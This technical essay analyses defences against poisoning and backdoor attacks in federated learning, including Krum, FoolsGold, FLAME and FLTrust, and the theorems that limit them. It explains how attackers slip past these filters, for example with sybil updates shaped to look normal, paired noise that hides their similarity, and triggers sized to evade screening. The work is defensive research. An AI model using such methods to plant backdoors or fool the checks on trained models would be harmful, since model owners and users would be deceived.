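Suppose the model has one parameter and ten clients send updates for it. Eight clients are honest, and their updates, measured from their average, are −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The other two are malicious, and both send 0.45 on the same scale.

Even a server that knew the honest average couldn't separate honest updates from malicious ones by distance. To catch the malicious pair, it would have to reject every update at least 0.45 from zero, which would also remove the honest updates at −0.9, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, a false-positive rate of 50%. Loosening the cutoff to 0.5 is worse, because the server still rejects those four honest clients but now keeps both attackers. The attackers' share of the average then rises from two in ten to two in six.

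Krum does no better. With $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, each client's score covers its six nearest neighbours. A malicious update has its twin at distance 0, two honest updates at 0.15 and three at 0.45, which gives

$$0 + 2(0.15)^2 + 3(0.45)^2 = 0.6525.$$

The best honest update is 0.3. Its neighbours are the malicious pair at distance 0.15, three honest updates at 0.3 and one at 0.6, so its score is

$$2(0.15)^2 + 3(0.3)^2 + (0.6)^2 = 0.675.$$

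When the honest values run from −0.9 to 0.9 and the attackers are at 0.45, Krum selects a malicious update. If the honest values shrink tenfold, to between −0.09 and 0.09, and the attackers stay at 0.45, any cutoff between 0.09 and 0.45 separates the two groups. Krum then selects an honest update with a score of 0.0171, while the malicious ones score 0.8631.

The table shows each rule's result in both cases; the ideal result is zero. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values.

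| Rule | Honest updates far apart | Honest updates ten times closer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Krum | 0.45 | 0 |

When the honest updates are far apart, all three robust rules do worse than the plain average. The trimmed mean, for instance, discards honest values at both ends and keeps the two malicious values in the middle. The attackers send the same value whether the honest updates are close together or far apart, so the whole difference comes from the honest clients.

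Real updates have far more parameters, but Krum compares them using the same kind of distance. An attacker can also deliberately place its update near the middle of the others. In a ten-client test in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a malicious client trained its update both to do harm and to look normal, and Krum selected that update in 26 of 40 rounds.

### FoolsGold looks for clients that are too similar

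*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) studies sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker, in federated learning with non-IID data. In its opening experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of a different MNIST digit, and two sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. The model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s because the sybils outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

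An attacker who can create clients freely may control most of them, so a defence can't rely on the majority being honest. Fung and colleagues relied on similarity instead. Every client's data are different, they reasoned, but sybils have a common goal and so "will contribute updates that appear more similar to each other than honest clients". FoolsGold turns this into a weight for each client:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, because a single round's update varies too much by chance.
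2. It computes the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between the totals of every two clients, with more weight on the parameters that most affect the model's output. Client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone is $v_i$.
3. It "pardons" clients that merely resemble a sybil. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies client $i$'s similarity to $j$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$ and rescales these values so that the largest is 1.
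5. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by the result.

With $\kappa = 1$, the value in most of the paper's tests, the last step turns any $\alpha_i$ below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, an honest client has a similarity of 0.6 with one of them, and another client resembles nobody. Both sybils get a weight of 0. Without pardoning, the honest client would get a weight of 0.09. Pardoning lowers its similarity to 0.6 × 0.6/0.95 = 0.38, which raises its weight to 0.99.

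Varied data helps FoolsGold because it makes honest clients' updates less similar. The defence can fail when honest clients happen to send similar updates or malicious clients send different ones. A lone attacker has no other malicious client to resemble, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with another defence for that case. Sybils can also work in pairs, with one adding random noise to its update and the other subtracting the same noise, which makes their updates less similar without changing the sum. This failed against FoolsGold on MNIST because the defence emphasises influential parameters, and much of the noise fell on parameters for the blank parts of the image.

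The assumption that attackers are similar is still in use. In *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that two attackers are closer together than two honest clients, and that an honest client and an attacker are furthest apart. The first part holds in the ten-client example because the malicious updates are identical. The second fails because the honest updates at −0.9 and 0.9 are much further from each other than either is from the attackers.

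### FLAME combines a filter with clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, did not expect a filter to catch every malicious client, so they added two further steps.

**Filtering.** The server computes the cosine distance between every two clients' models,

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}.$$

HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, then looks for one cluster of at least $n/2 + 1$ clients. The server rejects every client outside it.

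To clip the updates, the server measures the length $e_i$ of every client's update, including the rejected ones, and takes the median length, $S$. It then multiplies each remaining update by $\min(1, S/e_i)$. If the median is 2, an update of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its size, and one of length 1 stays as it is.

**Noise.** The server averages the clipped models and adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\lambda S$ to weaken whatever is left of the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and text and to 0.01 for network traffic. They prove that enough noise removes a backdoor from linear models, but they rely on experiments for deep networks.

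Earlier filters often split the clients into two groups and always rejected the smaller one, so they threw out honest clients even when nobody was attacking. They could also fail when attackers planted several different backdoors at once, because some malicious clients ended up in the honest group. A filter that looks for one majority cluster doesn't need to fix the number of groups in advance.

The paper presents FLAME as free of assumptions about how clients' data are distributed. This is nearly true of clipping, because if most clients are honest, the median length lies within the range of honest lengths, however varied the data. The filter's cluster has to contain the majority of updates, "which we assume to be benign", but the honest updates must also be close enough together to form a dense group that excludes the attackers. If skewed data scatter the honest updates, the densest group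 of more than half the clients may include attackers and leave out honest clients.

### How these defences did on varied data

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST and a set of face photos, with ten honest clients and five sybils that relabelled one class as another. Separately for honest clients and sybils, they varied the share of each client's data drawn evenly from all classes, from 0%, where a client held a single class, to 100%, where the data were IID. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of targeted images in every combination. Even with IID data, the sybils' false labels made their updates more similar in direction than the honest clients' updates. But this was a label-flipping attack without a trigger, and it always involved five sybils.

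Nguyen and colleagues tested FoolsGold against constrain-and-scale, a backdoor attack that penalises the malicious model during training for looking unusual. FoolsGold removed the backdoor completely from a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, but left backdoor accuracy at 100% on CIFAR-10 and on network traffic. They attribute the success on Reddit to the users' highly non-IID data. Krum failed on all three datasets.

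The FLAME paper tested its defence on CIFAR-10 at different levels of label skew, giving each client a fixed share of images from one class and drawing the rest at random. FLAME kept the backdoor accuracy of the constrain-and-scale attack at 0% at every level, even though the filter no longer detected the malicious models when skew was very high. Clipping and noise stopped the backdoor instead, with a small loss of main-task accuracy, which was 91.9% when 60% of a client's images came from its assigned class and 91.0% when all of them did. FLAME also stopped an edge-case attack at every Dirichlet alpha tested. However, these measurements come from a single round when the model was close to convergence, which the paper notes limits the loss of accuracy. They don't show what happens when the filter rejects the same honest clients throughout training.

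In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) ran the defences with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Half of all clients took part in each round. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with ASR first and main-task accuracy second.

| Defence | Alpha = 0.5 | Alpha = 1 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.4% / 77.8% | 84.6% / 78.3% | 86.6% / 80.2% |
| Krum | 2.1% / 45.6% | 0.6% / 44.9% | 1.1% / 69.5% |
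| Median | 81.6% / 77.1% | 76.4% / 76.7% | 85.1% / 80.1% |
| FoolsGold | 83.6% / 78.1% | 82.2% / 78.5% | 85.2% / 79.7% |
| FLAME | 78.3% / 72.8% | 16.0% / 72.4% | 0.9% / 77.2% |

FLAME's results here fit the argument about similar clients well. It blocked the attack on IID data but let most of it through at alpha = 0.5, which is not an extreme setting. The IID column is for a square patch trigger, and FLAME also kept two other attacks below 1% on IID data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, FLAME did worse at alpha = 1, where the data are less skewed, than at 0.5. The ASR was 99.2% at alpha = 1 and 22.6% at 0.5 on MNIST, and 94.4% and 44.2% on Fashion-MNIST. So more skew does not always make the defence worse, perhaps because it also weakens the attack.

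The median failed even on IID data, so similar clients are necessary for this kind of defence but not sufficient. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the median removed the backdoor but cut main-task accuracy to 50.1%, compared with 92.2% for a model trained without an attack. The two teams used different attacks and networks, and each tested rivals to its own method, so neither set of scores is a firm ranking of the defences.

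### What it costs to exclude honest clients

A filter that works badly can miss attackers, exclude honest clients, or both. These errors reinforce each other, as in the ten-client example, because excluding an honest client gives the remaining attackers a larger share of the average. Nguyen and colleagues use this effect to explain why some defences made attacks more successful than no defence.

False positives were common in FLAME's own tests. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 22.2% on Reddit, 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% on network traffic. They calculate this as the share of rejected models that were malicious, whereas the term usually means the share of malicious models that a filter catches. So more than three in four of the models FLAME rejected on Reddit and CIFAR-10 were honest. On all three datasets, main-task accuracy nevertheless stayed within half a percentage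 point of that of a model trained without an attack.

If clients hold similar data, excluding some of them does the model little harm, since the others have the same kinds of examples. With non-IID data, an excluded client may be the only one with a particular class. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, a single malicious client tried to plant a backdoor with the target label 7 in an MNIST model, and only one honest client held 7s. FoolsGold kept the ASR at 0%, but main-task accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised few 7s. FoolsGold probably penalised the honest client with 7s for resembling the attacker, since both were training the model to predict 7.

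Fung and colleagues also found that Multi-Krum, the variant that keeps several updates, performed especially badly on non-IID data. It removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the sybils' did, even though they had given it the exact number of sybils. Original Krum keeps only one client's update in each round. In Ding and colleagues' tests at alpha = 0.5, this brought accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, down to 20.9%, compared with 91.8% under FedAvg, and the ASR was still 61.5%.

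Overall accuracy can hide such losses. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. When Ding and colleagues readmitted rejected clients whose updates pointed in roughly the same direction as the trusted ones, accuracy on non-IID data rose by 1.3 points on average. They did not break this down by class, so the gain may have been much larger for rare classes. Their method also favours rejected clients that most resemble the trusted group, so it may give the least help to clients with the most unusual data.

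*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, and that this especially affects minority groups. Judging clients by their loss instead of their updates does not solve the problem, because *FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have a higher loss than ordinary clients. Methods that aim for fairness give high-loss clients more weight, and methods that aim for robustness give them less, so each undermines the other.

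### Domain skew is a separate difficulty

Label skew shows up in the updates that clients send. If a client has no cat pictures, its update reflects that, most directly in the output layer. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* is one of several attempts to infer a client's labels from its update. A server could use such estimates to compare only clients with similar mixes of classes.

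Accounting for differences in class mix doesn't help with domain skew. Suppose two clients hold the same ten classes in the same proportions, but one has photos taken by day and the other has photos taken at night. Their updates may still differ a great deal, because the model has to learn different visual features from each.

Domain skew can also look more like a backdoor, because an honest client can accidentally teach the model to link some detail of an input's appearance to a label. For example, if most of a hospital's patients have pneumonia and its scanner prints a small mark on every image, its local model may learn that the mark means pneumonia, just as it would if an attacker had added the mark as a trigger. The server receives an unusual update in both cases, and the update's distance from the others doesn't show whether anyone intended the link.

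Few experiments address this. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) note in *FL-CLEANER* that differences in how inputs look are hard to simulate unless a dataset comes with a natural division between clients, so most studies vary only the mix of classes and the amount of data. The skew tests of FoolsGold and FLAME described above are examples. FLAME's tests on Reddit users included natural differences between people's writing, but Nguyen and colleagues couldn't vary the size of those differences to find the point at which the filter fails.

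## Could a better aggregation rule do without both assumptions?

No aggregation rule can do without both assumptions if it uses only the clients' updates. When honest clients may hold unusual data, no rule can always tell a client with rare examples from a malicious one, and several theorems quantify the resulting error. However, these theorems limit only how accurately the server can train the model, not how often a trigger works.

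### Ten reports with two explanations

Suppose ten clients each report one number, and the server must estimate the average of the honest reports. Nine clients report 0 and one reports 1. The right answer is 0.1 if the client reporting 1 is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in both cases. Choosing between answers at random does no better on average.

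Wang and colleagues saw something very similar when they gave photos of Southwest Airlines planes to a malicious client, which labelled them "truck", and to ten honest clients, which labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the honest clients, but only when several of them took part in the same round. In another test, where the data were otherwise IID, Krum excluded an honest client that differed from the others only in having 588 extra photos of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum kept the backdoor out of that model, but the model did badly on WOW planes.

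### The error floor

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let $L_i$ be the loss of honest client $i$, and let $L$ be the average loss over the set $H$ of honest clients. The theorem assumes a limit $G^2$ on how much the honest gradients vary, whatever the model's parameters $w$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

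Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the clients may be malicious. For any training algorithm, there are then clients within this limit for which the final model $\hat{w}$ has

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\hat{w})\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta G^2}{4}.$$

The gradient is zero at the best model for the honest clients, so the inequality means that training does not reach that model. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude, $\delta G^2$; the factor of 1/4 comes from the proof.

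The ten reports are an example of that proof. If a client that reports $c$ has the loss $(w-c)^2/2$, the best $w$ is the average of the honest reports, and the size of the gradient is the distance from $w$ to that average. The ten reports have a variance of 0.09, so a limit of $G^2 = 0.1$ covers them. With $\delta = 0.1$, the floor is $0.1 \times 0.1 / 4 = 0.0025$, which is $0.05^2$.

Neither more rounds nor records of past rounds lower this floor, because a malicious client can behave in every round exactly as an honest client with odd data would. More data per client doesn't help either, although it brought the honest updates closer together in Yin and colleagues' analysis of IID data. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) derives a similar bound for systems that must also hide each client's contribution. That bound allows clients'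 data to be arbitrary and does not depend on the number of examples per client.

All this concerns the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues found an important exception. A large enough network may fit every honest client's data at once. For example, it can learn that Southwest planes are planes without getting anything else wrong, whereas no single number equals both 0 and 1. When the network can fit all the data, every honest client's gradient shrinks to zero at the same model. Honest updates therefore become more alike towards the end of training, and a malicious update stands out more. If the malicious share is small enough, a suitable rule can reach the honest optimum. However, a network that large may also have room for a backdoor.

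### What bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing repair

Some of the damage described in the previous section came from the rules themselves rather than from this unavoidable floor. Suppose 101 honest clients send updates, of which 51 are 1 and 50 are −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is 1, and Krum has to return either 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which puts the clients into small random groups, averages each group and passes the averages to the existing rule. With groups of two, about half the averages in this example are 0, and their median is almost certainly 0 too.

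Averaging clients' updates in groups of size $s$ cuts the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so the share of malicious inputs can also rise by a factor of $s$. If 20% of clients are malicious, up to 40% of pairs contain one.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing against a "mimic" attack, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client and so gives that client's data too much weight. No filter can distinguish the copied updates from the honest one because they are identical. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and MNIST images sorted by label, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median. Bucketing clients in pairs raised accuracy to 53.2% and 78.6% respectively, still well below the 92.7% under plain averaging.

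Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing's reliance on a favourable random draw weakens its worst-case protection. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies the usual aggregation rule.

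To measure the benefit, they give each aggregation rule a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ (unrelated to the $\kappa$ in FoolsGold). For every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that could be the honest ones, the rule's output $F$ must satisfy

$$\|F - a_S\|^2 \le \kappa V_S,$$

where $a_S$ is the average of the updates from $S$, and $V_S$ is their variance, meaning their average squared distance from $a_S$. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but no rule can get below $f/(n-2f)$. For Krum and the median, $\kappa$ stays roughly constant however few clients are malicious. Mixing first brings it down to at most

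$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1),$$

which does shrink with the malicious share. For a rule with $\kappa = 2$, the new limit is 0.24 when 1% of clients are malicious. At 10% it is 2.7, so the proof promises no improvement there.

The tests are more encouraging than the proof. Allouah and colleagues split MNIST among 17 clients with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1, made four of them malicious and ran five attacks. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

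| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing greatly improved every rule's accuracy under attack, but accuracy remained below the 98.0% achieved without an attack. The reported figures are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, which makes all the methods look better than they are, and none of the five attacks was a backdoor.

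Even with mixing, the server must ignore the honest outlier among the ten reports. With $f = 1$, the nine clients that report 0 are a possible honest set, and their variance is zero. The definition therefore requires any rule with a finite $\kappa$ to return exactly 0, which is off by 0.1 if the tenth client is honest.

### How many malicious clients are too many

If honest clients hold similar data, a robust rule can in principle work as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that varied data lower this limit, known as the breakdown point. They replaced the fixed limit $G^2$ on the variance of honest gradients with

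$$G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2,$$

so that honest clients may disagree more when the model is far from its optimum. This condition, called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, covers simple problems that the fixed limit excludes, such as fitting a straight line by least squares.

For smooth, strongly convex losses, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless the malicious share $\delta$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even below that point, it can't guarantee an excess loss smaller than

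$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The proof again uses two groups of clients, either of which could be the honest one.

With $B^2 = 2$, the breakdown point is 25%. The middle fraction is 0.17 when 10% of clients are malicious, 1 at 20% and 6 at 24%. With $B = 0$, the fraction would be only 0.46 at 24%. A federation that looks fairly safe with 20% malicious clients can therefore be close to collapse at 25%.

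Allouah and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding data from a single class, and between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with nearest-neighbour mixing.

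In more recent work, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allowed for clients that estimate gradients from small batches. They separated the error due to random batches from the error due to varied data. Momentum, which here means that each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, removes the lasting error from batches. The error from varied data remains, and it is of the order of

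$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

They proved that no analysis based only on $\kappa$ can improve on this. Their proof uses an artificial aggregation rule whose error is as large as its $\kappa$ allows, so a real rule might still do better. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, momentum improved accuracy, but it remained lower than with training on honest clients alone.

### Finding a backdoor in the finished model

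A server that can't filter updates reliably could inspect the model for backdoors afterwards, but two of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard in general. Another suggests that backdoors are hard to rule out in the first place.

The last of these links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a normally trained model misclassifies them. Wang and colleagues proved that if such alterations exist for a set of inputs, there is also a change to one layer's weights that makes the model misclassify the unaltered inputs. The layer's response to the ordinary examples stays the same. The size of the weight change is at most

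$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alterations, $m$ is the number of inputs to misclassify, and $\rho$ is larger when the layer's responses to different examples are more distinct. If tiny alterations fool a model, a small change to its weights may therefore be enough for a backdoor.

The proof requires a fully connected network with a layer at least as wide as the total number of ordinary and backdoored examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with backdoored examples added, that layer would need more than 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a malicious client can steer the averaged model to them. The evidence for that comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

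Detecting a backdoor has been proved NP-hard, even when the defender has a function that labels every possible input correctly and only has to check whether the network ever disagrees with it. This means no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the result concerns the hardest networks and counts any disagreement as a backdoor, so it doesn't rule out a method that finds small patch triggers in typical image classifiers.

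Their other result concerns search methods that follow the model's gradient. Suppose a network and the correct function agree except on images whose average brightness is above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both are constant on all other images. The gradient on those other images is zero, so it can't guide the search toward the bright ones. If every pixel value is drawn uniformly at random, the chance of hitting a bright enough image falls exponentially with the number of pixels. But real photos aren't random pixels, and many are bright, so this result supports using rare triggers more than it proves them undetectable.

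### Low training error does not mean a low attack success rate

The error floor and the breakdown point concern the honest clients' average loss. If no honest client has images with the attacker's trigger, that loss doesn't depend on what the model does with such images. A flexible model can therefore be optimal for the honest clients and still have an ASR of 100%. A model can also miss the optimum without containing a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors as an open problem.

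A rule with a finite $\kappa$ can still have a high ASR. Krum's $\kappa$ is finite, which in theory limits how far its output can be from the honest average. Yet in *Bypassing Krum* (2026), an attack designed for this rule achieved an ASR of 98.0% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 at alphas between 0.3 and 0.7, while main-task accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 90.7%.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when attackers can only change labels and clients' data differ enough, the plain average's learning error is of the best possible order, so robust rules can't always beat it. This fits the mimic results, but it doesn't justify relying on FedAvg against backdoors, given the high ASRs in the earlier experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who add a trigger, because they change the inputs as well as the labels.

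Theory written for backdoor defences has much the same gap. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between the combined update and the honest average, but not the attack success rate. If a small weight change is enough to plant a backdoor, such a bound helps only if it is smaller than that change. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) also works towards a theory specific to backdoors.

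Most of these theorems also assume that malicious clients can send any update, while many backdoor attackers only poison their data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this difference matters for accuracy on new examples. They measured how much the model can change when one honest example changes. For convex losses and a malicious share $\delta$ of at least a third, poisoned data add on the order of $\delta/(1-\delta)$ to this change, while arbitrary updates add at least on the order of $\sqrt{\delta/(1-2\delta)}$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches a half. They have no strong lower bound for arbitrary updates at smaller shares, including the 10% or less that most backdoor studies assume.

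### Changing what the server knows

The ten reports are ambiguous only because the server has no other information. One remedy is to make honest clients more alike before they report. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss that clients train on so that honest gradients line up better despite different data, and reports much better results than existing methods when clients' data vary. The error floor still holds, because this approach reduces $G$ instead of improving the aggregation rule.

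The server can also use its own evidence, such as a few trusted examples or an outside model that already recognises the classes. If trusted examples showed that reports of 1 were legitimate, the server could keep the tenth client. Ruan and colleagues' analysis explicitly excludes methods that use clean server data.

The server then needs good enough evidence. *Bant* (2025) scores clients with a "trial function", the loss on a small sample that the server holds. When clients' data differ, the sample comes from one trusted client's distribution, and the method relies on that distribution being similar to the rest. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) also uses a trial function, and explicitly assumes that it accurately approximates the honest clients' objective. A trial sample without unusual examples would give the server little reason to trust the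 tenth client.

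## What does a clean server dataset provide, and why is it hard to have?

A server with its own correctly labelled examples can estimate how the model should change and compare each client's update with that estimate, however many clients are malicious. Krum, the median and FLAME can only compare clients' updates with one another. However, relying on the server's data favours honest clients whose data resemble it, and the server may be unable to collect data that represent every client.

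### How FLTrust scores clients

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a "root dataset" of about 100 clean examples. Each round then has five steps:

1. The server sends out the global model, and each client $i$ trains it and returns an update $\Delta_i$.
2. The server trains its own copy on the root dataset, just as a client would, which gives a server update $\Delta_0$.
3. The server gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, or zero if the similarity is negative:
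$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right).$$
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and adds the result to the global model:
$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i.$$

Rescaling defeats simple model replacement, because multiplying an update by ten no longer changes its effect. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues consider more likely to come from honest clients.

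Setting negative scores to zero lowered the error rate on non-IID MNIST data from 28% to 5% when there was no attack. FLTrust uses the server's own update only as a reference and leaves it out of the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a trust score of 1, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 6% for the normal version.

### An example with three clients

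Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). One honest client has data much like the server's and sends (0.8, 0.6). Another honest client has rare data that mainly affect the second parameter, and sends (0, 1). A malicious client sends (6, 8), which the server rescales to (0.6, 0.8).

All three updates now have length 1, so each client's trust score is simply the first number in its update.

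| Client | Rescaled update | Trust | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common data | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 57% |
| Honest, rare data | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 43% |

The new global update is about (0.71, 0.69). Rescaling has removed the attacker's tenfold advantage, but the trust scores give the attacker 43% of the weight, compared with 33% if the server had weighted the rescaled updates equally. The honest client with rare data has no influence.

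A broader root dataset would help the client with rare data. Suppose the server adds some examples like that client's, and the server's update becomes (0.8, 0.6). The trust scores are then 1 and 0.6 for the two honest clients and 0.96 for the attacker, so the client with rare data gets 23% of the weight. The attacker still gets 38%, because its update points in a direction between those of the two honest clients.

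FLTrust therefore needs honest clients to resemble the server's data, but not one another. Cao and colleagues proved that FLTrust's model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, whatever the number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that every client's data and the root data come from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so it is very loose for a large network and 100 root examples.

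### How well it works with representative data

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor attack that multiplied its updates by 100 reached an ASR of 100% under FedAvg and 96% under the median, but 2% under FLTrust. FLTrust's error rate on ordinary images was 18%, compared with 16% for FedAvg without an attack. The ASR under FLTrust was at most 3% on all six datasets, and on MNIST it stayed close to zero even when 95% of the clients were malicious.

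The CIFAR-10 clients differed only moderately. Half of each class's images went to one group of ten clients and the rest to the other 90. The chance that two of a client's images shared a class was about 28%, close to the 25% for a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5. The backdoor was also easy for FLTrust to stop, because it relied on scaling. Cao and colleagues did design an attack specifically against FLTrust, but it was meant to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor.

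Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested a backdoor attack in which malicious clients did not scale up their updates. Ten clients with non-IID sketches trained the last layer of a classifier that was already accurate, and the server held 1,000 root images. With three malicious clients, the attack success rate after 50 rounds was 21.9% under FedAvg and 1.8% under FLTrust. With five, it was 31.3% under FedAvg and 4.0% under FLTrust, although the FLTrust rate was still rising slowly.

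FLTrust achieved this without excluding any clients. In the test with three attackers, trust scores averaged 0.42 for honest clients and 0.22 for malicious ones, which cut the attackers' combined weight from 34% to 18%. The ASR fell by much more, so Perifanis and Pavlidis think rescaling also helped. The malicious clients kept a positive score because 80% of their data was clean, so most of what the model learned from them was correct. Each configuration ran only once, and the attackers did not try to evade the defence.

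### What happens when the root data are biased

In their main tests, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset at random from the clients' pooled data, then removed those examples from the clients. A real server could not do this, so they also tested root datasets with too many examples of one class. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where an unbiased root dataset has 10% of its examples in each class.

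| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| Error rate, attack designed against FLTrust | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |
| ASR of the scaled backdoor | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias in the root dataset but failed abruptly between 60% and 80%, even with no attacker. In the last column, the model misclassifies 90% of ordinary images, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, so the ASR of 0% there doesn't show that the defence worked. At 60% bias, the model performed almost normally without an attack, but the attack designed against FLTrust did serious damage. *XFED* (2026) reports the same pattern on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where a more biased root dataset lowered FLTrust's accuracy and made it more vulnerable to attack.

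These tests varied only the mix of classes. The root images came from the same collection as the clients' images, so the results don't show what happens when the server's examples look different from the clients'.

### FLTrust when clients differ strongly

The worked example suggests that FLTrust should get worse as clients' data become more varied, but the evidence for backdoors is less clear. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) trained ten clients to detect attacks in network traffic. The trigger added a fixed amount to several features of a traffic record, and the backdoored model labelled the record harmless. The server's root examples were separate from the clients' data, and each result is an average over six runs.

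On their main dataset, FLTrust's ASR was 86% at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1, and 98% to 99% at alphas of 0.3, 1 and 10. FedAvg's ranged from 92% to 100%. FLTrust failed even at the higher alphas, where clients held similar data, so skew can't be the main cause. Qin and colleagues also found that FLTrust's ASR was no higher under extreme skew than under mild skew.

The size of the trigger mattered more. With a trigger half the standard size, the ASR was 23% under FLTrust and 40% under FedAvg. With a trigger at least twice the standard size, the ASR was close to 100% under every defence. FLTrust did better on another traffic dataset, where it reduced the ASR of a strong trigger from 99.9% to 58.6%.

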